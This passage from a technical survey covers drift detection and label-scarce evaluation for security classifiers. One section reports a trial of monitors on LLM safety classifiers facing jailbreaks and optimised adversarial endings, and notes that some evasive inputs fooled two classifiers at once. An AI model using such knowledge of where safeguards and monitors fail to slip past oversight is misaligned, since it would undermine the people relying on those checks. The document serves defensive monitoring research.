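Part of that drop comes from real differences between apps from different markets. When the same type of classifier was trained on both classes from Google Play alone, its score fell from 0.81 on Google Play apps to 0.26 on apps from the other markets. The drop was much larger when the market had predicted the label in training but indicated the wrong label in testing. The 0.81 score also shows that the classifier could learn to recognise malware within Google Play, where the market did not reveal the label.

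## Detecting change without labels

Every score in the previous section came from labelled data, and an operator seldom has labels for this week's traffic. Most monitoring therefore starts with the classifier's inputs, its scores and explanations of those scores, which an operator can record without labels. With a neural network, the operator can also record internal representations, the lists of numbers that the network computes from each input before producing a score. If a second classifier is running, the operator can record the items on which the two disagree. A monitor compares recent records with a reference sample from a period when the classifier worked well, and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

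### How far the data have moved

The population stability index (PSI) sorts a feature or score into bins and compares how full they are. If a bin holds a share p of the reference items and a share q of the recent ones,

PSI = Σ (p − q) · ln(p / q)

Suppose half of last month's flows lasted less than a second, and this month 80% do. The bin for short flows adds (0.5 − 0.8) · ln(0.5 / 0.8) = 0.141 to the population stability index (PSI), and the other bin adds (0.5 − 0.2) · ln(0.5 / 0.2) = 0.275. The PSI is 0.42, well above the usual alarm level of 0.25. That level is only a convention and ignores sample size. With ten bins and two samples of 100 flows each, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18.

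The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance needs no bins. For every value x, it compares the share of items at or below x in the two samples, and it reports the largest difference:

D = max |F_recent(x) − F_ref(x)|

In the example, D is at least 0.3 because that is the difference at one second. Two samples of 100 flows from the same source would give a D above 0.19 only about 5% of the time.

Both measures usually take one feature at a time. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records, including internal representations with thousands of numbers. It uses a similarity k, which is 1 for identical records and approaches 0 as they move apart:

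MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are reference records and y and y′ are recent ones. If the two samples come from the same source, records are on average as similar across samples as within them, so the result is zero.

Rare attacks barely affect any of these numbers. On the network from the first section, 100 flows in a million belong to attacks, so D could rise by at most 0.0001 even if every attack changed completely. To detect that, a standard KS test would need about 370 million flows in each sample, which is about a year's traffic. Counting alerts works much better. The classifier there raised about 1,100 alerts a day, 99 of them real. If attackers learned to evade it completely, the daily count would drop by 99, about three times the random variation expected if alerts are independent. However, a 10% rise in harmless traffic would hide the drop.

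### Errors that leave no trace in the inputs

In the two-feature example, half of the training flows carried S, the suspicious time-to-live value. Suppose half of the flows on a new network also carry S, but it is no longer related to attacks. The PSI and KS distance for S are both zero, even though the classifier's accuracy has fallen from 95% to 50%.

A monitor could still catch this by comparing features jointly, in this case S and Z, the sign of port scanning. S and Z had the same value in 81.5% of the training flows, because both were related to attacks, but they now have the same value in only 50%. The PSI is zero for each feature alone and 0.47 across the four combinations of S and Z.

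Sometimes no combination of features reveals the change. Suppose a vulnerability detector has learned that functions in one team's formatting style tend to be flawed. The team then adds a check where outside files enter the program, which makes all of these functions safe without changing their code. The detector still gives each function the same score, and every measure of change computed from that code stays at zero, even though all the warnings about these functions are now false.

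In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) created such a change deliberately. They fitted a simulator to a survey on mental health in the technology industry and trained XGBoost to predict which respondents had sought treatment. The strongest predictor was whether a condition interfered with the person's work. They weakened the link between interference and treatment in 20 steps, by up to half, without changing the distribution of the inputs. Precision fell from 0.78 to 0.69. KS tests on the interference feature never came close to raising an alarm, and neither did a monitor that checked how well a few combined variables could reconstruct each record.

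The data are simulated and unrelated to security, but the blind spot doesn't depend on them, because a statistic computed only from inputs cannot change if the inputs don't. More usefully, an auditor can run the experiment before release. Lafrance and colleagues took the five features with the highest SHAP scores and weakened their links to the label one at a time. Only the change to interference pushed precision below their limit of 0.70. An auditor could do the same with suspected shortcuts, then use scarce labels to check the links that matter. The exact breaking point is uncertain, with a 95% interval over 50 repetitions that ran from a 21% weakening to a 44% weakening.

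### Repeated tests and betting

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate is reasonable if it is run once. If an operator runs it daily on unchanged data and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 79%, and the expected number over a year is about 18. Testing many features also raises the chance of a false alarm. In the survey experiment, an alarm based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of the PSI, went off at 14 of 21 steps because at least one of 22 features exceeded the limit. The simulated inputs came from the same distribution at every step, so these alarms carried no information about the drift.

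Not every stray alarm is due to chance, though. Lafrance and colleagues also ran 462 KS tests, and at nine of the 21 steps at least one was significant at the 5% level. At eight of those nine steps the significant feature was age, and its p-value never rose above 0.23 at any step. Such consistently low p-values would be very unlikely if the simulated ages matched the real ones, so the simulator probably reproduced age slightly wrong from the start. Lafrance and colleagues instead attribute the significant results to the number of tests.

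A betting test limits false alarms no matter how often someone checks it. It works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the data have changed. The gambler multiplies the money by 1.2 whenever a new score is above the median of the reference data and by 0.8 whenever it is below. If nothing has changed, new scores are equally likely to fall on either side, so the average multiplier is 1 and the gambler cannot expect to gain. If 80% of scores now lie above the old median, the money grows by about 10% per item and passes 20 units after roughly 30 items.

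Ville's inequality gives the limit. If W is the gambler's wealth and the data have not changed,

P(W ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 20 units. If this happened with a probability above 1/20, the expected wealth would exceed the one unit the gambler started with, which is impossible in a game with no expected gain. An alarm set at 20 units therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever sounding falsely. This bound holds only if the gambler chooses each bet before seeing the item and never goes into debt, and if the reference value, here the true median, is correct.

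The simple version reacts slowly after a long quiet period, because fixed bets on unchanged data usually lose money. After 1,000 quiet items, the gambler in the example would typically need about 230 changed items, rather than 30, to reach 20 units. One remedy is the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which in effect sends in a new gambler with one unit at every item and adds up all the gamblers' wealth. This gives up the lifetime limit, but *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that an alarm at c units guarantees an average of at least c items before a false alarm. To average no more than one false alarm in ten days on a network with a million flows a day, c has to be ten million. Even then, the test in the example would react within about 160 flows of a change.

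### A trial on safety classifiers

The most detailed recent trial of such monitors is Leong (2026), *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, which tested them on four text-moderation classifiers that decide whether a message to a language model is harmful. Each stream contained 500 harmless messages followed by 300 from a new source. A KS monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200. The trial had 800 runs, covering every combination of four classifiers, five kinds of new source and two window sizes, each repeated 20 times at random.

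The monitor passed in 694 of 800 cells (86.8%). To pass, it had to raise its first alarm after the change and stay silent on a separate stream of harmless messages. It never missed a change altogether. In the other 106 cells, it raised an alarm too early, on the harmless stream, or both. With the smaller window, the average delay was 39.7 items.

The table shows the delay, measured in items and averaged over both window sizes. The long texts hid a harmful passage among harmless ones. Jailbreaks are messages written to make a model break its rules, and the adversarial endings are strings that a program optimised to fool a classifier.

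| Classifier | Paraphrases | Singlish | Long texts | Jailbreaks | Adversarial endings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

Adversarial endings took the longest to detect with DeBERTa and the shortest with Llama Guard, so an operator can't assume a monitor tuned on one classifier will work as well on another.

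These results measure how quickly the monitor detected constructed changes in the scores. Leong states that they do not measure loss of accuracy. The streams went from harmless messages to mostly harmful ones, so even a perfect classifier would have triggered the alarm. In two-thirds of the long texts, the software had cut off the harmful passage before scoring, so the monitor was reacting to the harmless text around it.

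The changes were also far more abrupt than most attacks on a network. With a window of 100, a delay of 40 items means 40% of the window came from the new source. In a simulation where new messages stayed a fixed share of the stream, the KS monitor needed a share of at least 20% to detect them 80% of the time. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4% but took about 930 items. At 100 attacks per million flows, a window of 100 flows would almost always contain no attack.

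Ordinary variety in the harmless messages caused more trouble. When Leong replaced the uniform messages with a mixture that included creative writing, computer code and longer conversations, the KS monitor's false-alarm rate for DeBERTa rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%. A network operator should therefore set thresholds on the network's own traffic, including its backups and quiet weekends. CUSUM's behaviour remains unclear, since its false-alarm rate was 100% in one run and 6.6% in another.

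The size of the reference sample mattered more than the choice of test. In one experiment, new messages gradually rose to 30% of the stream. The KS monitor detected four of ten such changes with a reference of 100 scores and all ten with 500. With the same 500 scores, it detected changes after 27.5 items on average, compared with 35.7 for a betting test. The betting test also needed a good reference. In simulations, its false-alarm rate was at most 0.8% when the average score was known, but as much as 4.5% when the average was estimated from 500 scores.

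### Changes in explanations

Input monitors also raise alarms about changes in features that the classifier ignores. A monitor can avoid many of these alarms by tracking how much each feature contributes to the classifier's decisions. *Online Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems with Explainable Concept Drift Detection* (Drago, Lorusso and colleagues, 2026) describes an intrusion detector that works this way. For every batch of 1,000 records, it computes each feature's importance without labels, either by averaging SHAP attributions or by shuffling one feature at a time and counting how many predictions change.

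The system then compares the new importances with those from a reference batch:

δ = (1/|U|) · Σ |I_new(f) − I_ref(f)| / (max(|I_new(f)|, |I_ref(f)|) + ε)

The sum runs over U, the features that rank near the top in either batch, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If one feature's importance halves and another's stays the same, δ is 0.25. Because the measure is relative, a drop from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as a drop from 0.4 to 0.2. A KS-based test compares the seven latest values of δ with earlier ones and raises an alarm if they differ. The system requests labels only after an alarm, then retrains on a few batches.

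Drago and colleagues tested the system on NSL-KDD, the older intrusion dataset. They combined its training and test sets so that unfamiliar traffic appeared suddenly and later disappeared. The system detected both changes after a slight delay and used 5.4% of the labels. With an adaptive random forest, its average F1 was 0.965, compared with 0.989 for a version that received every label. With an adaptive form of XGBoost, the scores were 0.928 and 0.978. These losses are modest given how few labels the system used, but the paper reports results for only this dataset and for an abrupt change that made static classifiers visibly worse.

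An analyst learns which features contributed to an alarm. If a source port or timestamp suddenly becomes important, the classifier may have started to rely on a shortcut in the new traffic. The analyst can test this by editing the feature and checking whether the classifier's output changes.

The blind spot remains because the importances depend only on the classifier and its inputs. In the two-feature example, shuffling S changes half the predictions, and shuffling Z changes none. Both figures stay the same after S loses its link to attacks, so δ is zero.

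### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Operators would usually prefer an estimate of current accuracy to a measure of how far the data have moved. The simplest estimate is the classifier's average confidence, but classifiers are often overconfident on unfamiliar data. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed a rule that corrects for some of this:

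1. Measure the classifier's error rate on labelled data from the original environment.
2. Find the confidence threshold that leaves exactly that share of the items below it.
3. Take the share of new items below the same threshold as the new error rate.

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 10% of the original items, and 10% of all the original items have a confidence below 0.7. If 25% of new items fall below 0.7, the estimated accuracy on the new items is 75%.

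The rule worked well on many image and text datasets. On naturally shifted versions of ImageNet, a large image-recognition benchmark, one form of it was off by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with 6.0 for average confidence. It did much worse when the new images showed unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, with errors of about 18 points on one such dataset. A new malware family is also an unfamiliar subtype of a known class, so security operators should expect to face this problem often.

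Garg and colleagues also proved that no method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled data in every situation. Suppose the number of flows that look like port scans doubles. If attackers have become more active, a larger share of the alerts is real. If the company has installed a harmless tool that scans its machines to inventory them, most of the new alerts are false. The inputs could be identical in both cases, so any estimate relies on an assumption about what caused the increase.

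Confidence-based estimates assume that a classifier is less confident where it is more often wrong, and a shortcut breaks that assumption. The two-feature classifier is 99% confident when S and Z agree and 77% confident when they conflict. On the network where S is uninformative, they agree half the time, so the classifier's average confidence is 88%, but its accuracy is only 50%. The threshold rule estimates 86.5%, which is hardly better, if some of the flows with equal confidence are counted as errors to make step 2 exact. A classifier that had learned S alone would be 95% confident on every flow, before and after the change, and both methods would estimate its accuracy at 95%.

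Garg and colleagues studied a case in which the threshold rule works even though the classifier uses a shortcut. The classifier also uses a core feature that is sometimes weak but never wrong. Errors and low-confidence items both occur when the shortcut is misleading, so they increase together and the estimate stays correct. This result doesn't apply to the two-feature example, because Z is wrong 15% of the time, and few features in security are never wrong. The estimate also becomes too high if strong values of the core feature disappear, as they might when attackers slow down their scans.

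Analysts who review the least confident predictions tend to miss mistakes caused by a shortcut. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) explains that a model with a learned shortcut makes these mistakes confidently, so a method that requests labels for uncertain items tends to pick ones the model already gets right.

### Disagreement between two classifiers

Another way to estimate the error rate is to train two copies of a classifier on the same data with different random settings and measure how often they disagree. Garg and colleagues found this method less accurate than their threshold rule on nearly all of their datasets. On Amazon product reviews, it was off by 17.9 points, compared with 1.6 for the threshold rule. The method is especially weak when classifiers learn shortcuts, because two copies trained on the same data will probably learn the same one. If both follow S, they never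 disagree, so the estimated error rate is zero even though each is wrong on half the flows.

Disagreement is more informative to an operator if the two classifiers cannot share the shortcut. Suppose one can use every feature and relies on S, while the other has no access to S and relies on Z. They disagree on 18.5% of the training flows and on 50% of the flows from the new network. With two possible labels, exactly one classifier is wrong whenever they disagree. Their error rates on the new network therefore add up to at least 50%, so at least one of them is wrong on at least 25% of those flows. This holds without any assumption about how the data have changed.

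Two classifiers can agree and both be wrong. Disagreement also doesn't show which classifier is faulty. S and Z would also disagree on 50% of flows if S had stayed reliable and Z had become useless. An analyst can find out which one is faulty by checking a small sample of the disputed items. Leong also used a second classifier to look for deliberate evasion. It exposed many evasive inputs, but some evaded both classifiers.

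### Weighted conformal martingales

A monitor that reacts to every change in the mix of traffic will raise many unnecessary alarms. Prinster and colleagues designed a betting test that allows for such harmless changes. The test scores how strange each item is, for example by the gap between the classifier's prediction and the true label, and then ranks each new item against the reference items. If 4 of 99 reference items are stranger than the new one, its conformal p-value lies between 0.04 and 0.05. When nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, and a gambler who bets on these p-values cannot expect to gain. Mathematicians call the gambler's wealth in such a fair game a martingale. If very strange items become common, the gambler's wealth grows large and the test raises an alarm.

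The weighted version changes how much each reference item counts. Suppose 20% of the reference flows are backups, which the classifier predicts badly, and the company then makes more backups until they account for half of all flows. An ordinary conformal martingale would count the additional backups as evidence of a problem. The weighted one multiplies each backup in the reference data by 0.5 / 0.2, or 2.5, and every other flow by 0.5 / 0.8, or 0.625. The weighted reference data then has the same share of backups as the new traffic, and the test raises an alarm only if backups or other flows have become harder to predict.

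A second martingale, which uses only the inputs, runs alongside the main one. If only the second grows, the mix of inputs has changed but the weights have corrected for it. If both grow, the inputs have probably changed too much for the weights to correct. If only the main one grows, the relation between features and labels has probably changed.

The limit on false alarms holds under three conditions: the relation between features and labels must stay the same, the weights must be correct, and a new item may depend on which items came before but not on their order. An alarm is evidence that one of the first two has failed. Prinster and colleagues call the third condition bag sufficiency. They added it in a later version of the paper, after finding a three-observation counterexample to the original theorem.

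Network traffic can easily violate the third condition. A port scan produces hundreds of similar flows in a row, and an attacker may try a new method because the previous one has just failed. The order of past flows then helps predict the next one, so the limit no longer applies.

Correct weights are also hard to obtain. A program usually estimates them by learning to tell old inputs from new ones. When Leong tried a related weighting method on the internal representations of the four safety classifiers, the program separated old from new perfectly for three of them. It therefore rated every old message as unlike the new ones and gave them all the same minimum weight, so the weighting had no effect. Compressing the representations to 32 numbers fixed this for the two classifiers on which Leong tried it, at least for the jailbreaks.

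Prinster and colleagues tested their method on medical spending, bike rentals, superconductors and images, not on security data. When the relation between features and labels changed in the medical data, the main martingale raised an alarm after an average of 116 items. A method that tracks errors directly, with a similar limit on false alarms, took an average of 537. But the main martingale needs the true label of every item it scores. Without labels, only the martingale on inputs can run, and it would not raise an alarm for the shortcut whose frequency stays the same.

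## Measuring errors with few and late labels

Labels would reveal the errors that input monitors cannot detect. But security teams get labels for only some of their data, often months late, and mostly for items the classifier has already flagged.

### Which errors come to light

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues examined alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. From December 2020 to July 2022, the center's monitoring tool raised about 25,000 alerts a day. An automatic system handled 45% of them, which left nearly 14,000 a day for a security team of nine people. Yang and colleagues traced 0.01% of the alerts to successful attacks and 27% to failed attempts. Another 49% had correctly matched a rule but had a legitimate explanation, such as a scan by a security company. The researchers could not explain the remaining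 24%, so an alert doesn't always lead to a label.

Missed attacks raise no alert, so they are even harder to label. The centre's analysts documented 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, and network alerts could not have revealed four of them. In one of the 11, the attacker entered a database server through an account with no password, which triggered no alert. The first alert came when the attacker used the server to scan 250 other machines. Without that scan, the team might never have found the break-in. Known attacks therefore probably include too many that trigger alerts, and recall measured on them will tend to be too high.

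Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), which covers the security company's investigations in 2025, gives a median of 14 days between a break-in and its discovery, and 122 days for espionage. In 34% of all cases an outside organisation told the victim about the breach, and in 14% the attackers did. Intrusions that used a backdoor called BRICKSTORM lasted 393 days on average, but standard log retention is 90 days. By the time a team learns that its classifier missed an attack, the flows it needs to label may therefore be gone. These figures also exclude undiscovered intrusions.

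Flaws in code can take even longer to find. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* estimates that a vulnerability stays in open-source software for about four years on average, ranging from two years in the Chromium browser to seven in OpenSSL. So some functions labelled "safe" in a current dataset contain flaws nobody has found, and a detector that flags them is marked wrong.

The venture fund Pebblebed analysed 125,183 bug fixes in the Linux kernel, including fixes for bugs that were not vulnerabilities. The share of bugs found within a year rose from 0% for those introduced in 2010 to 69% for those introduced in 2022. Part of that rise is an artefact, because a bug introduced in 2022 that takes ten years to find cannot be in the data yet.

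### Labels from other detectors

Malware researchers often take their labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through many antivirus programs. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (2020) reports that these programs took about 19 days to detect the majority of threats in two datasets. Most studies use a single snapshot of the results, so they may label new malware as harmless because the antivirus programs do not yet detect it.

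Agreement between antivirus programs is weaker evidence that a label is correct than it seems. *AVMiner* (2022) cites a study that followed the labels of 14,000 files for a year and found that antivirus vendors influence one another. If several vendors copy one company's mistake, their agreement looks like independent confirmation. A new classifier tested against these labels then scores better if it repeats the mistake than if it labels the file correctly.

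Waiting for better labels before training a detector can inflate its measured recall. In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015), a detector caught 72% of malware at a false-positive rate of 0.5% when its training labels had been available before the test files appeared. Its measured recall rose to 91% with training labels collected much later, which no operator could have had at the time. A fair test should therefore train the detector on the labels available on a given day, but score its predictions with the best labels available now.

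### What a clean random sample can hide

To estimate recall, analysts have to check items the classifier did not flag. Suppose the classifier reads 1,000,000 flows and flags 1,000, of which 300 prove to be attacks. The analysts then check a random sample of 2,000 of the 999,000 unflagged flows and find no attacks.

If a share p of the unflagged flows were attacks, the chance of finding none in n checks would be (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when

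p ≈ 3 / n

If 2,000 checks find no missed attacks, the statistical rule of three puts the upper limit on their rate, p, at about 3/2,000, or 0.15%. That would mean about 1,500 missed attacks, so recall could be as low as 300 out of 1,800, or 17%.

Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 items a day by hand. At that rate, 2,000 checks take 25 days. Showing with the same confidence that recall is at least 75% would take more than a year, because attacks are so rare that analysts would have to check about 30,000 random flows and find no attacks.

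Analysts can usually find missed attacks faster by checking flows that almost triggered an alert. Suppose they check a random 1,000 of the 20,000 unflagged flows nearest the threshold and find five attacks. This implies about 100 missed attacks in that group. If the classifier caught 300 attacks, its recall is at most about 75%, and lower if it also missed attacks elsewhere.

The 75% upper limit on recall is uncertain because it is based on only five attacks. A 95% interval for the number of attacks missed near the threshold runs from about 33 to 233, so the upper limit could be anywhere between 56% and 90%. The other 979,000 flows could still contain about 1,500 attacks, so the new sample barely raises the lower limit.

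### Weighting the sample

The two samples cannot simply be added together, because flows near the threshold had a much higher chance of selection. Dividing five attacks by 3,000 checks and applying the result to all the unflagged flows would give 1,665 missed attacks instead of 100. The correct estimate weights each attack by the inverse of πᵢ, its probability of selection:

estimated missed attacks = Σ 1 / πᵢ

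The sum runs over the attacks in the sample. Near the threshold, the analysts checked one flow in 20, so each attack there counts as 20. Elsewhere they checked about one in 500, so each attack would count as 500. Finding a single attack there would raise the estimate from 100 to 600 and cut estimated recall from 75% to 33%.

*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant, 2020) presents a method that chooses these probabilities automatically. It starts with a model of how likely each item is to be positive, then updates the selection probabilities as labels arrive to make the estimate of the chosen score as precise as possible. In experiments with fixed labelling budgets, its estimates had smaller average errors than those of earlier methods. With any such method, an auditor should give every item some chance of selection, because weighting cannot correct for a group that nobody samples.

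A shortcut can make a classifier miss attacks that such a method rarely samples. Suppose a classifier relies only on S, the time-to-live value from the first section. If attackers disguise this value, the classifier gives their flows a 95% probability of being harmless, just as it does for ordinary traffic. None of these attacks will be near the threshold, so checking the flows there could make recall look high.

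An auditor who suspects S can sample by another feature instead. Suppose the classifier has missed 400 attacks, and 340 of them are among the 5,000 unflagged flows that show signs of port scanning. A random check of 500 of these 5,000 flows would find about 34 attacks, whereas 500 flows chosen at random from all the unflagged ones would probably contain none. The auditor should still check some flows purely at random, because the classifier may also have a shortcut that nobody suspects.

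### Planted attacks and flaws

A security team can also launch its own attacks, or insert flaws into a copy of its code, and count how many the classifier flags. By the rule of three, if it flags all 60 planted attacks, its recall on attacks of that kind is at least about 95%. The 60 examples must be independent, and 60 runs of one script may be little better than one. Mandiant also recommends measuring how long people take to detect and respond to realistic test attacks. This can reveal alerts that analysts overlook, which a test of the classifier alone would miss.

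Planted flaws can help estimate how many real ones remain. In the AI Cyber Challenge, the finalists' systems found 54 of 63 planted flaws and 18 previously unknown real ones. If real flaws were as easy to find as planted ones, the software would have contained about 21 real flaws, with three still undiscovered. The total would be higher if unfamiliar kinds of flaw were harder to find.

Planted tests can also introduce shortcuts. In the alerts that Yang and colleagues studied, the most persistent "attacker", active on 573 days, turned out to be an undocumented scanner that a member of the security team had set up to test the automatic blocking system. A classifier trained on these alerts could learn the scanner's address and then appear to perform well in every later test from the same machine.

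*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* (2026) shows how much test results depend on which attacks are included. It uses the CSE-CIC-IDS2018 dataset, whose creators staged different attacks on different days. Three types of classifier had macro-F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.82 with a random split, but only about 0.02 when trained on the earliest 60% of all flows and tested on the rest. Seven attack types were missing from the earlier data, and the random forest had a recall of zero on each. A planted test that repeats familiar attacks would not reveal this weakness.

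In another version, the classifiers trained on the earliest 60% of each attack type's flows, and their scores stayed around 0.8. The paper concludes that known attacks changed little over time. The evidence for this is weak because many of the earlier and later flows probably came from the same staged session and shared its accidental features.

Planted tests are more informative when the team adds harmless controls. The team can send ordinary traffic from the attacking machine at the same hours as the planted attacks, and make harmless edits in the same coding style as the planted flaws. If the classifier flags these controls too, it may have learned to recognise the test rather than the attack or flaw. The team should also change machines, tools and programmers between tests, and keep planted items out of the training data or at least mark them clearly.

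### Referring uncertain cases to people

In selective classification, the classifier decides the cases where its confidence is high and refers the rest to analysts. Coverage is the share of cases it decides. Lowering coverage should lead to a lower error rate among those cases only if the classifier's errors are concentrated where its confidence is low.

Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested this on 224,965 Android apps from 2021 to 2024. They trained ten classifiers on the first year's apps, then retrained them every month with true labels for 400 of the most uncertain new apps. In a separate simulation, they set a monthly threshold intended to refer about 400 apps to analysts. Some classifiers had more than one confidence score, so there were 16 combinations of classifier and score.

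On average, the 400 most uncertain apps contained between 17% and 31% of a month's errors, compared with 12% for a random choice of apps. Reviewing those apps would therefore have missed more than two-thirds of the errors, whichever score the operator used. The table gives percentages averaged over 30 months for three classifiers, each with two confidence scores.

| Classifier | Confidence based on | F1 on all apps | Errors among the 400 most uncertain apps | F1 on accepted apps | Apps referred |
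|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | Predicted probability | 38.5 | 30.3 | 31.1 | 9.9 |
| DeepDrebin | Conformal p-value | 38.4 | 26.7 | 45.4 | 11.4 |
| HCC | Predicted probability | 39.1 | 27.4 | 25.8 | 10.2 |
| HCC | Comparison with training apps | 39.1 | 17.2 | 43.2 | 16.2 |
| CADE | Predicted probability | 38.3 | 21.4 | 2.7 | 23.6 |
| CADE | Distance from known classes | 38.3 | 18.0 | 42.5 | 12.7 |

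Referring uncertain apps lowered F1 on the remaining apps in nine of the 16 combinations. The two versions of HCC made identical predictions, but F1 on the remaining apps fell by 13 points with one confidence score and rose by four with the other. The 1% of predictions that CADE's distance score ranked as most confident were wrong 16.8% of the time, about twice the average error rate.

Referring apps to analysts can improve overall results even when F1 on the accepted apps falls. Suppose a classifier correctly detects 50 malicious apps, misses another 50 and raises 50 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.5. It then refers 40 of the correct detections, ten of the misses and ten of the false alarms. F1 on the accepted apps falls to 0.2, but if the analysts judge all the referred apps correctly, the combined F1 rises to 0.6. Herzog and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out the results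 of the analysts' review.

Every combination lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 per month, despite monthly retraining with new labels. For 13 of the 16 combinations, the confidence score also became worse over time at separating errors from correct predictions. The number of referrals drifted too, and one version of CADE referred about twice as many apps as planned. An operator would need to check both the workload and the accepted cases regularly.

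Results were more encouraging on older datasets, and on two of them F1 stayed roughly level or rose. But the confidence score could become less reliable even as F1 rose. On one of these datasets, with 50 new labels a month, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points per month. Over the same period, the probability that a wrong prediction received a lower confidence score than a correct one fell from 76% to 46%, slightly worse than chance.

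### Training on the classifier's own verdicts

Pseudo-labelling needs no new labels from people. The classifier predicts labels for recent data, then trains on its most confident predictions as if they were true. If some of these predictions are wrong, retraining can make the classifier more confident in the same mistakes, a problem called self-poisoning.

ADAPT, the system developed by Alam and colleagues, tries to limit this by setting separate confidence thresholds for malware and harmless files. Each month it updates both thresholds:

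new threshold = λμ + (1 − λ)τ

Here τ is the base threshold for the class, μ is the classifier's average confidence in its recent predictions of that class, and λ controls how much the recent data matter. On one Android dataset, the base thresholds were 0.96 to 0.98 for harmless apps and 0.63 to 0.70 for malware. The higher threshold for harmless apps reduces the risk of labelling disguised malware as harmless, while the lower threshold for malware lets more new malware into the training data.

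ADAPT also creates altered copies of its training examples and blends pairs of examples, which makes the classifier less overconfident. It then retrains on the original labels, the pseudo-labels and these artificial examples.

The gains were largest where the data had changed most. On Android apps from 2020 and 2021, ADAPT raised XGBoost's F1 from 44.9% to 57.1%, while retraining XGBoost on all the true labels gave 68.3%. On a Windows malware dataset, ADAPT raised XGBoost's F1 from 99.2% to 99.6%. Earlier self-training methods sometimes made classifiers much worse. On malicious PDF files, two of them had F1 scores of 61% and 30%, while standard classifiers that were never updated scored 97% to 98%.

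A few true labels helped far more than the pseudo-labels. With true labels for the 50 most uncertain Android apps each month, XGBoost had an F1 of 81.3%, and adding ADAPT raised it only to 81.7%. The tests probably differed in other ways, since retraining on every true label gave only 68.3%. Even so, an operator who can get 50 true labels a month should not rely on pseudo-labels alone.

The two-feature example shows how pseudo-labels can strengthen a shortcut. Suppose the classifier follows S and moves to a network where S is right only half the time, while Z, the sign of port scanning, is still right 85% of the time. The classifier labels 10,000 new flows according to S and adds them to its 10,000 original flows. S now matches 97.5% of the labels in the combined data, up from 95%, while Z matches 67.5%, down from 85%. Retraining on the combined data would make the classifier rely more on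 S, although S is right only half the time on the new network.

A stricter threshold would not solve this. Keeping only predictions with at least 95% confidence would leave the 5,000 flows on which S and Z agree. The pseudo-labels for these flows are 85% correct, but both features match all of them, so the new data contain no evidence against S. True labels for flows on which the features disagree would provide that evidence.

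An attacker could also submit files designed to receive the wrong pseudo-label. Alam and colleagues did not test ADAPT against such attacks and describe defence against targeted poisoning as an open problem.

### Recalibrating with recent labels

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. When the data change, an operator can recalibrate it by collecting recent labels and fitting a curve that converts its scores into new probabilities. This takes much less work than retraining, but it leaves the classifier's internal rules unchanged.

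*The Evaluation Protocol Is the Hidden Variable* tested recalibration on a random forest trained to recognise denial-of-service floods in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The test data came from two days of attacks in another dataset, CIC-DDoS2019. Before recalibration, the forest labelled almost everything harmless, and its Matthews correlation coefficient was slightly below zero on both days. Its average calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, was above 0.9.

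The researchers then recalibrated the forest with labels for the earliest 1%, 5% or 10% of each day's flows and tested it on later traffic. When they used 10%, the calibration error fell to 0.11 on one day and 0.02 on the other. But the correlation reached at most 0.26 on the first day, compared with 0.71 on the second. An operator who monitored only calibration would have thought that the classifier had recovered on both days.

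The likely reason is how well the forest ranked flows before recalibration. On the second day, it already gave most attacks higher scores than harmless flows, so moving the threshold was enough. On the first day, its ranking was barely better than chance, and good calibration cannot make up for that. About 97% of the flows in CIC-DDoS2019 were attacks, so a classifier that gave every flow a 97% probability of being an attack would be almost perfectly calibrated but could not tell attacks from harmless flows.

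A shortcut can cause this kind of ranking error. The two-feature classifier gives a flow with a suspicious time-to-live value and no scanning a 77% probability of being an attack, but gives a scanning flow with a harmless-looking value only 23%. On the network where S has become useless, the true probabilities are 15% and 85%, respectively. A curve that always assigns higher probabilities to higher scores cannot correct the order of these two flows, so the operator has to retrain the classifier.

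The paper's buffer, which it calls small, held 1% of the flows, or about 21,000 labels on the first day and 12,000 on the second. At 80 labels a day, collecting them would take about nine months and five months, respectively. Analysts could label much of a flooding attack in bulk, but quieter attacks would take far more work. The paper recommends retraining as the default response to drift, although it didn't test whether retraining on the same labels would have worked better.

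### Tracking the error rate as labels arrive

An operator who receives labels regularly can monitor the error rate directly and ignore changes in the data that do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that remains valid however often the operator checks it. It works as follows:

1. Choose a loss to monitor, such as the error rate, and the largest increase ε that is acceptable.
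2. Use labelled data from the original environment to calculate U, an upper bound on the original loss.
3. Whenever new labels arrive, calculate Lₜ, a lower bound on the average loss since deployment.
4. Raise an alarm if Lₜ > U + ε.

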